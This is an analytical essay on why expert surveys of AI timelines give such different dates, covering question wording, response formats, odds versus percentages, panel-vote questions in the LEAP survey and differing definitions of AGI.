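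In the same survey, North Americans expected HLMI in 74 years and Asians in 30. The table shows that both groups therefore expected machines to do every task decades before they could do the job of an AI researcher. The gap appears even for this one job, which every respondent knew well, so it does not depend on the word "all" or on some obscure occupation being automated last. The figures for truck drivers and retail salespeople show that mentioning an occupation does not by itself push dates back.

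This pattern fits the idea that an occupation is more than a list of tasks. Driving a truck is close to a single task, but an AI researcher has to choose a problem, notice that a result looks wrong, abandon one approach for another and keep a project going for a year. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years AI would be able to run a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference. That covers a large part of the job, but perhaps not the part researchers consider hard.

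A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that people see more obstacles when they think about something in detail. AI researchers know more about the difficulties of their own work than about those of other jobs, such as selling shoes. When the 2023 respondents named a job likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). Professional pride may explain some of these answers.

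A result from labour economics may also suggest that automation looks harder when people consider work in more detail. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) describes how Frey and Osborne had experts rate 702 American occupations as wholes and arrived at a figure of 47% at high risk of automation. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn broke the occupations down into tasks, the share at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Thinking about tasks made automation look harder in that work, but easier in Grace's surveys. The amount of detail could explain both results. Economists who list a job's tasks find some that machines do badly. In the AI surveys, the people asked about occupations had to go into detail, while the others judged "every task" at once. The comparison is only suggestive, because the share of jobs at high risk is a very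 different quantity from the date at which the last job becomes automatable.

The order of the questions would strengthen this effect, because a respondent who has just said that the last job will take 90 years can't consistently say that all jobs will take 40. Nobody asked the other group to name the hardest task and date it, and there are signs that they didn't do so on their own. The 2023 respondents expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 24 years, but a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. Machines that can do every task must also be able to solve such a problem, so the HLMI date shouldn't be the earlier one. The difference is only three years, most of the answers came from different people, and one could argue that such a problem is not an ordinary task for human workers. Still, it suggests that many respondents took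 "every task" to mean something like "nearly every task". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, remarked that the literal wording sets a high bar, since it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. If respondents did not take it literally, part of the gap exists because the HLMI date is too early, not because the date for occupations is too late.

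Respondents may also have pictured different machines when answering the two versions. "High-level machine intelligence" suggests a single general system, while "machines could be built" for any occupation suggests a separate engineering project for each. This difference could push the dates in either direction. Respondents who thought many specialized machines would be easier to build than one general system might have given full automation the earlier date. Those who expected general intelligence to arrive as one breakthrough might have thought it would handle every task at once, while thousands of separate projects would take longer.

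Of these explanations, working through particular jobs first seems the most likely to account for a large part of the gap. The main alternative is that respondents had a richer idea of what an occupation involves. The gap appeared three times, but this doesn't help to choose between the explanations because the team used nearly the same questions each time. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having a random half of the people asked about occupations skip the individual jobs, and a random half of those asked about tasks first name the task they think will be automated last. If the gap shrank sharply in those groups, that would suggest the preceding questions caused it rather than the definitions.

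### Are the two questions logically equivalent?

The gap is surprising only if the two definitions describe the same or nearly the same event. The argument that they do starts from the fact that every occupation consists of tasks. Once HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including every task in every occupation, so every occupation is fully automatable. Full automation therefore can't come later than HLMI, and it might come earlier, because some tasks, such as bringing up one's own children, belong to no occupation. For any given year, a consistent person should rate full automation at least as likely as HLMI. As groups, the respondents rated it less likely.

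In 2017, Grace and colleagues called the question about all occupations "logically similar" to the one about all tasks. Adamczewski writes that the two predictions should in principle be the same. The wording gives this view some support, since the definition of full automation refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines could carry out.

The weak point is the premise that every occupation consists of tasks. A hospital might have one machine that takes blood, another that lifts patients and a third that updates records, each better and cheaper than a nurse at that one thing, and still need a nurse to decide what a patient needs next. Defenders of equivalence can reply that deciding what to do next and moving between tasks are themselves tasks, so HLMI by definition covers them. The argument holds if "task" means anything a worker has to do, but it isn't clear that respondents read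 the word so broadly. The surveys' own examples of tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, encourage a narrower reading.

Grace and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that the relationship between tasks and occupations "is debatable", and they call the gap a framing effect only to the extent that the two terms refer to the same event. A commenter on titotal's *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, a post about a different expert survey, had doubts about the label. The commenter had borrowed "framing effect" from AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs that survey, but then checked the psychological definition and found that it seems to apply only when the information stays the same.

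Whether someone who fully understood both questions would contradict herself by giving different dates depends on what she means by a task. If a task is anything a worker does, a later date for all occupations is a contradiction, and the gap is a framing effect. If tasks are short, separate pieces of work, she can consistently expect machines to master all of them decades before they can do every job, because the two questions are about different things. The surveys did not ask respondents which meaning they had in mind, so the gap could well be partly a framing effect and partly a real difference between the questions.

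### Quoting one date

People who cite these surveys usually give only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2024 paper and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The sample is small, but news coverage has followed the same pattern. When the journal version appeared in 2025, PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, which omitted the later date, 2116.

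The team's third estimate gives only weak support for preferring the HLMI date of 2047 to the full-automation date of 2116. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But each researcher's area is much narrower than the full range of tasks, and the projection assumes that the remaining distance is no harder than the distance already covered.

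Reports can also get the definitions wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the 2047 date and cites the 69-year gap as evidence of framing effects. But it defines HLMI as requiring machines only to match a typical person in most professions. That much lower standard comes from an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Grace and colleagues started from that definition in 2016 and deliberately made it more demanding. The mistake makes a gap of decades look unsurprising, because doing most professions as well as a typical person is plainly easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply.

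Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers, giving tasks and occupations equal weight and taking the median forecast instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that most readers will remember only one number, and that offering two lets them pick whichever suits their existing opinion. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge answers from people who gave years and people who gave probabilities, although those answers also differ.

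Combining the answers about tasks and occupations is harder to justify than combining a year for a given probability with a probability for a given year. The latter two are points on the same curve, while tasks and occupations may be different subjects. The date 2073 comes from weighting tasks and occupations equally, which is a choice, and another weighting would give another date. No respondent was asked a question that 2073 answers. A one-sentence summary would do better to say that in 2023 AI researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of machines being able to take over every occupation by 2116.

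## Does it matter whether people give a year, a probability or a forecast of others' votes?

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) combines two kinds of answer. Half of the researchers named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities format), and half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year (the fixed-years format). Grace and colleagues report that those who named years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities put the even chance at 34 years.

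### Two formats, two curves

In both formats, people give three points on one curve, so a consistent person's answers should fit the same curve. A researcher might answer in both formats, a month apart, with no AI news in between. In January she names years for fixed probabilities, giving HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40. In February she gives probabilities for fixed years, putting HLMI at 15% within 10 years, 35% within 20 and 65% within 40. Straight lines between her January points let us compare the two sets of answers at 10, 20 and 40 years.

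| Years from now | Chance implied by her January answers | Chance she gives in February |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 15% |
| 20 | 58% | 35% |
| 40 | 90% | 65% |

Her answers put an even chance of HLMI 15 years away in January and about 30 years away in February. These answers contradict each other, because someone who thinks HLMI is as likely as not within 15 years can't give it only a 35% chance within 20. The two formats therefore produce a clearer framing effect than "all tasks" and "all occupations", where whether the answers conflict depends largely on what counts as a task.

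In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one format for every question about timing, so no one could contradict themselves in this way. The contradiction is instead between two groups that should have been alike. By the raw medians, the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 50% in one group and 30% in the other.

Adamczewski found that the effect extends beyond HLMI to forecasts of when machines will be able to replace retail salespeople. People asked for a probability gave a median chance of 50% by 2043. Of those asked for a year, about 85% named 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

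An earlier survey found a similar effect with a different definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 289 machine-learning researchers, most of whom took part in late 2019. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. According to the paper, the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter.

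That percentage needs converting because the researchers modelled the logarithm of each person's time to a 50% chance. A coefficient in such a model is close to a percentage change only when it is small, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.570. Timelines in that format were therefore e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57 times as long, or about 43% shorter. With the reported standard error of 0.195, the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 61% shorter, which includes the 50% reduction found in 2023.

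Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the result to add that it would not be statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The correction requires stronger evidence when a study tests many possible predictors, because some may appear to have an effect by chance. A chance result is less of a worry here because Grace's team had already found the effect in 2016 and found it again in 2022 and 2023.

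The choice of format may also affect whether opinion seems to have changed. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people who had answered the 2016 survey about HLMI again. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift that could be due to chance. When the researchers tested the formats separately, they found a significant change among people giving probabilities (p = 0.03) but not among people naming years (p = 0.86). With so few people, that difference may also be due to chance, but it is still a reason to compare surveys within one format. The 2023 survey's shift to earlier dates appears in both formats, since even the later of the two dates, 34 years away, was nearer than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years.

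### Do the numbers on offer act as anchors?

Zhang and colleagues left the cause of the effect to future research. One possible cause is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Respondents may also take the numbers in a question as a hint about which answers are reasonable.

The percentages in the fixed-probabilities format could influence answers. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that it will become nearly certain at some point, and a sceptic has to write "never" or an enormous number of years to disagree. In the fixed-years format, she can enter 0% for all three years.

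Reluctance to give high percentages can't be the whole explanation, though. For the job of retail salesperson, people giving probabilities put the chance by 2073 at a median of 90%, and more than a quarter of them said 100%. But most people naming years put the 90% point much earlier than 2073.

The years offered could also act as anchors, and a difference between two surveys hints that they do. For milestones such as writing a bestselling novel, the fixed-years version of the 2016 survey offered 10, 20 and 50 years. For the same kind of question in 2019, Zhang and colleagues offered 1, 5 and 10 years. The combined forecasts moved earlier for 13 of 18 milestones, and the date for a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain the bestseller result, but the nearer years on the questionnaire could also have contributed.

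Among people who had also answered in 2016, those asked for dates at fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent in both surveys) gave later dates for milestones in 2019 than before (p = 0.041). That fits the idea that changing the years offered in the other format made those forecasts earlier. But the group was small, and the 2019 criterion was stricter because a laboratory had to have achieved the milestone and made it public, whereas in 2016 the milestone only had to be feasible. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to be asked about either 10, 20 and 40 years or 20, 50 and 100 years.

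Grace and colleagues do not know which format gives more accurate dates, so they weight the two equally. Some evidence on the formats comes from outside AI. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people supplied values for fixed percentages, and in the other they divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. Each person's accuracy scores in the first and fifth surveys of a series had a correlation of 0.58 with fixed percentages and 0.26 with fixed ranges.

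Fixed percentages were therefore better at identifying consistently good forecasters. That is useful for choosing forecasters, but it doesn't show that the format gives less biased dates for an event decades away. Fixed percentages also confused some people, whose five values fell where they should have risen. The other format has the same problem in AI surveys. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates than for earlier ones, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

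Adamczewski notes that, with effects this large, a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. He still favours combining the formats, arguing that a summary has to average over something. That is reasonable for a headline figure, provided readers know that the question format alone could have halved or doubled the number of years a researcher predicted.

### Percentages and odds

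The largest effect of this kind concerns human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 forecasters. It also surveyed the public, and 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that humanity would die out by 2100.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to give the chance in the form "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million. The median in the first survey, 5%, was 750,000 times as high. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 2% in the first survey and 1 in 30 million in the follow-up.

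These answers came from members of the public. Williams and the institute describe them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. The follow-up did not test the tournament's AI experts or its superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Grace and colleagues cite the result as a warning about their own survey, but suggest that the effect might be smaller among AI researchers because of their expertise and mathematical training.

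The institute also changed the form of the answer and the examples at the same time. A list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents could lead people to give probabilities as low as one in millions, even without the "1 in X" format. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing some people the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, and asking others for odds after showing them only examples of common events.

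It is unclear whether the result carries over to dates for AGI. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, used it to show how strongly the presentation of a question can affect answers. One of the criticised survey's co-authors replied that the result concerns the difficulty of eliciting very small probabilities, which is a narrower problem than question wording in general.

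The reply seems right for most questions about AGI dates, because many of the answers fall between 10% and 90%, where "1 in 10" and "1 in 2" are as familiar as the percentages. Below 1% there are few convenient percentages, so a person who means "possible but very unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. This could affect questions about the near future. In 2023 the median answer for the chance of full automation of labour within 10 years was 0%, which could mean anything from 0.4%, rounded down, to no chance at all.

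### Forecasting what a panel will say

A survey can also ask people to predict what others will conclude. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported its first results that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For one question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

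The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but Bouchard pointed out that respondents had not given a probability. Suppose one panellist is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure of it. If the first thinks a higher share is about as likely as a lower one, both should answer 30%. Their answers don't show how sure either of them is, or how likely either thinks slow progress is.

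Bouchard compares this to an election forecast. With good polling, a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote could have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. People often confuse the two numbers. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen using forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election. People who read that Hillary Clinton was predicted to win 53% of the vote put her chance of victory at about 60% on average, while the forecasters put it at 74%.

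titotal, who took up Bouchard's criticism, worked out how far a vote share could differ from a belief. Let p be a panellist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share she expects to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With p = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, the average she expects is about 36%. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average they expect, so her best answer would be 36% rather than the 23% she believes. If LEAP scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

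By the same formula, we can infer little from the published figure about how likely panellists think rapid progress is. If a panellist who answers 23% holds those views about the panel, she puts the chance of rapid progress at only about 4%. If she expects 10% of the panel to be wrong either way, she puts it at about 16%. She puts it at 23% only if she expects everyone on the panel to judge correctly whether rapid progress has happened, or if the errors she expects in each direction happen to cancel out.

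All this assumes that respondents understood the question and did the arithmetic, and many probably didn't. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and wasn't restated at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it, and members of the public answered it too. titotal thinks many people likely gave their own probability of each scenario, or the probability that it would win the vote.

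### The defence and the correction

FRI asked about votes because it wants to score its forecasters, and in 2030 people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. A vote of the panel gives a definite result to score against. Ezra Karger of FRI also argued that asking forecasters to predict the panel's view helps to set aside their own fixed opinions. His example was Bob, who will stubbornly say "rapid" whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his peers will say. A commenter on titotal's post added that researchers often ask about other people's views because respondents may be reluctant to admit their own.

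titotal accepted the point about scoring but not that a single question could separate Bob's view from his opinion of the panel. An expected share of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. It could equally come from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the criticism had no large effect on the results, since each of the report's five main findings was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it did not undermine the report as a whole, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general and that FRI's introductory post had cited this one twice.

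The new wording describes the question accurately, but it may not describe what respondents meant. Anyone who misread the question as asking for their own probability gave an answer that the old wording describes better. Changing the report cannot fix this, because the survey did not record how people understood the question.

titotal's remedy was to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, then for the chance that it would be the panel's most common choice, and finally for the share of the panel that would recognise it if it happened. The direct question would show what the expert believes, and the other two would give FRI something to score. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study, does report probabilities: economists gave a 47% chance that a moderate scenario would most closely match the world in 2030, and a 14% chance to a rapid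 one. The difference between that 14% and LEAP's 23% can't be put down to the format, because the institute questioned different people at a different time.

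## How much depends on what the definition of AGI requires?

In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, put the arrival of the first "general AI system" at November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI, provided it comes before 2100. The two definitions share almost no requirements. For example, Metaculus requires the system to assemble a model car, while LEAP's definition leaves out all physical work.

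One person could give both dates without contradicting herself, so the two questions are about different things and the gap between the answers is not a framing effect. It is harder to tell how much of the 20-year gap comes from the definitions and how much from differences between the people who answered.

### The parts of a definition

The breadth of a definition is how much human work a machine has to cover to meet it. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out "most human professions". They later thought they should have explained "most", since it could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could do only a few dozen very common jobs would cover many workers but few professions.

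A percentage is clearer, but definitions differ in what it is a percentage of. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues required machines to do more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks. LEAP requires at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. In an economy of ten office jobs with 100 tasks each, if AI could do 98 tasks in nine of the jobs and 60 in the other, it could do 942 of the 1,000 tasks. That would meet the 2019 definition but not LEAP's, because AI could do only 60% of the tasks in one job.

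The human standard is the person the machine has to match or beat. Müller and Bostrom chose "a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The phrase is also odd for skilled work, because a typical human can't perform surgery. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare or what resources to allow. LEAP partly answers this objection by setting the standard at the 90th percentile of professionals in the occupation in 2025. Fixing the year keeps the standard from rising as professionals get better with the help of AI.

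Whether a machine counts as AGI can depend on its cost. Müller and Bostrom set no cost limit, so a machine that matched lawyers but cost fifty times their pay would qualify. The definition of HLMI in Grace's surveys requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. Under LEAP's definition, they can cost up to five times as much.

A definition can also require that the system be available outside the developer's laboratory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when common products use it, and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

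Some definitions describe a single system, and others count everything that machines can do collectively. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked about both in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, for which they surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They didn't use "AGI" or any similar term, but asked about shares of "human tasks", meaning all the different tasks that people are currently paid to do.

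The two Metaculus questions replace shares of work with tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the "general AI" question, gives the four criteria:

- The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges ask difficult questions, exchanging text, images and audio, to try to tell it apart from a person.
- With suitable robotic hardware, it must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.
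- It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject.
- It must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The criteria for "weakly general AI" are easier: a less demanding Turing test, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and an old Atari game.

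| Survey or question | Breadth | Human standard | Physical work | Cost limit | What must exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | Typical human | Not excluded | None | One machine intelligence | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | Typical human | Not excluded | None | Many systems or one | 2028 to 2068 |
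| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid for the task | Not excluded | None | Machines collectively | 2060 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, 2026 | Four tests | College-educated person | None | None | One publicly announced system | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI, 2026 | Four harder tests | Fixed scores that some people can reach | Assembling a model car | None | One publicly announced system | November 2030 |
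| LEAP, 2026 | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | Five times human cost | A commercially available system | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates from polls taken between 2012 and 2019 reflect what people expected before ChatGPT and are no guide to what the same people would say now.

### When the same people judge several thresholds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer the cleanest evidence on breadth, because each respondent dated several thresholds. Of 203 people who responded, 164 completed the survey. These were the median numbers of years until an even chance:

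| Share of paid tasks | Separate systems between them | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | (no question) |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

Going from 50% of tasks to 90% added 15 years. The next nine percentage points added another 25, so these experts expected the last tenth of human work to take about as long as everything before it. Requiring one system for the whole range made less difference, adding seven or eight years at the 90% level and nothing at the 99% level. (When the researchers fitted curves to the answers and combined them, a single system added about eight years at 90% and six at 99%.)

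The medians somewhat understate the effect of breadth because the researchers left out answers of "never". All fifteen people who gave that answer for at least one scenario gave it for 99% of tasks, but only five gave it for 50%.

Everybody saw the thresholds in the same rising order, which may have affected the answers. Someone who has just said 25 years for 90% of tasks knows that 99% must take longer, and may add extra years to mark the difference. A person asked only about 99% might have given an earlier date. Researchers could check this by also asking separate random groups about one threshold each.

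Müller and Bostrom's survey raised the human standard while keeping the breadth of work the same. Respondents first dated machines that could match a typical human in most professions. They then assumed such machines existed and estimated the chance that machines would "greatly surpass" every human in those professions within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. If the chance grows steadily between those points, it reaches 50% after about 19 years. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors, the median for 30 years was lower, at 50%. Raising the human standard could therefore move a date by decades, though hardly any definition of AGI requires machines to greatly surpass everyone.

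Definitions of AGI based on the share of tasks a machine can do have a fixed order, since a machine that can do 99% of tasks can also do 90%, but definitions based on milestones may not. In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence about four milestones, one of which was going beyond human intelligence. For the other three, the median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for doing as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), 2040 for passing a Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

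The respondents disagreed about the order in which the milestones would arrive, even though the medians suggest one. They agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the others. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes several of their reasons. One expert thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine posing as a person has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

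The Turing test was ambiguous. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that some participants asked which version to consider, and that the researchers, in conversation, steered them towards an hour-long test rather than a five-minute one that a chatbot might pass by trickery. The length turned out to matter. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that a language model had passed a five-minute version, 15 years before the survey's median date for an even chance of passing the test. The survey had only 21 participants, all at a conference for believers in AGI, so its dates deserve little weight. The disagreement about order is more informative, because it means that people can't always say which of two definitions is stricter.

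In the spring 2026 survey, LEAP's experts also forecast when AI would reach a much narrower threshold, completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. Their median date was 2030, two decades before their date for AGI.

### Why the gaps between surveys are harder to read

The definitions may not explain every difference in the last column of the comparison table, since two surveys with nearly the same definition got different dates. In 2018, Gruetzemacher's respondents gave an even chance of machines collectively doing 90% of paid tasks within 25 years, or by about 2043. A year later, Zhang's respondents gave an even chance of machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks by 2060. The second definition is slightly stricter, but that seems unlikely to explain a 17-year difference.

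The methods and samples also differed. Gruetzemacher asked everyone to name years for fixed probabilities, a format that tends to produce earlier dates, while Zhang used that format for only half of the sample. Of Gruetzemacher's 164 respondents, 45 came from a conference on human-level AI. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' statistical model, these respondents' predicted time until AI could do 90% of tasks was about half as long as that of the others (e^(−0.676) ≈ 0.51).

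A stricter definition can even come with an earlier date. When Zhang's team used their own method to re-analyse the 2016 answers about machines doing every task, they got 2058, two years before the date for their own, much looser definition in 2019. The looser definition cannot be the reason for the later date.

Zhang's team asked 49 people about the 2016 definition again, and they gave a date 16 years later than the 2060 given for the looser definition. The difference is in the expected direction, but the definition may not explain all of it. The 49 were a separate group who had answered the question before, and one of the years on their questionnaire was 40 years ahead instead of 50. Randomly splitting the new sample between the two definitions would have been far more informative.

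Forecast dates also vary widely when the definition stays the same. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares three groups who forecast AGI by Metaculus's four criteria. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and more interest in AI, gave roughly the same chance by 2029. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by 2027, and in February 2026 they gave the same chance by 2029. The differences reflect both who answered and when, since ChatGPT came out between the first two forecasts.

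Recent forecasts diverge in the same way. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. LEAP's experts gave a date 20 years later, although their question also excludes physical work and requires only 90% of tasks. LEAP's standard of the 90th-percentile professional may be higher, and its question has other conditions. Still, most of the gap probably comes from who was asked, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters volunteered and LEAP recruited its panel to represent a wider range of expertise.

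RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people who share a definition and the same information still disagree substantially. The evidence here fits that conclusion. It also makes single-date summaries of old surveys doubtful. For example, AI Impacts' list of past surveys gives 2074 as the even-chance date from Gruetzemacher's survey, which is the respondents' combined date for one system doing 99% of tasks. Their date for separate systems doing 90% of tasks was three decades earlier.

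### What LEAP's 2050 means

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. It must also outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors.

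This question avoids the main fault of LEAP's earlier question about rapid progress. Panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, rather than the share of the panel they expected to agree, so the answer is a real probability. But it is the probability that a majority will judge AGI to have arrived, which could come later than AGI itself. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by years of argument about whether it covers every occupation, should give a date later than 2045.

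The median expert put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by any year is the chance that it happens at all, multiplied by the chance that it happens by that year if it does. For 2050 that is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

| Year | Chance by then, if before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
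| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

These experts' answers therefore imply that AGI becomes as likely as not several years after 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so steady growth between them gives 2057 or 2058. The conditional chance seems to rise a little faster soon after 2050 than later, which would move the date about a year earlier. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, which implies a 40% overall chance by then.

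The calculation is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two sets of answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Take three experts:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Her own overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Expert B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Expert C | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 32% |

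Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 32%. If the experts who were surest of AGI also expected it soonest, the two figures would probably be much closer. The exact answer requires both answers from each expert.

Readers can easily overlook the condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading describes "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and anyone who reads only the heading will miss the other 20%, which covers AGI arriving after 2100, AGI never arriving, and the panel being unable to agree.

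It is also not certain which definition the panellists used. A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is a stricter standard than beating the 90th percentile, although the footnote sets no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. The panellists probably used the more detailed definition in the main text, but anyone who quotes the 2050 date should check the questionnaire first.

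The forecast may already be out of date. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

### What is lost without a definition

In autumn 2023, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered, 45% called it somewhat or very likely, 49% somewhat or very unlikely, and 6% didn't know. The center describes AGI in its write-up as AI that can apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks and domains but does not say whether respondents saw this description.

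Elon's respondents seem more optimistic than LEAP's experts, whose answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The 45% is a share of people, not a probability, but opinion was so evenly split that the middle respondent must have been close to the line between likely and unlikely. Experts are unlikely to have become less optimistic between 2023 and 2026, given the progress in those years. A looser idea of AGI among Elon's respondents could explain the difference, since many systems "apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks" without beating top professionals in every office job. The difference could also come from which experts were surveyed, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

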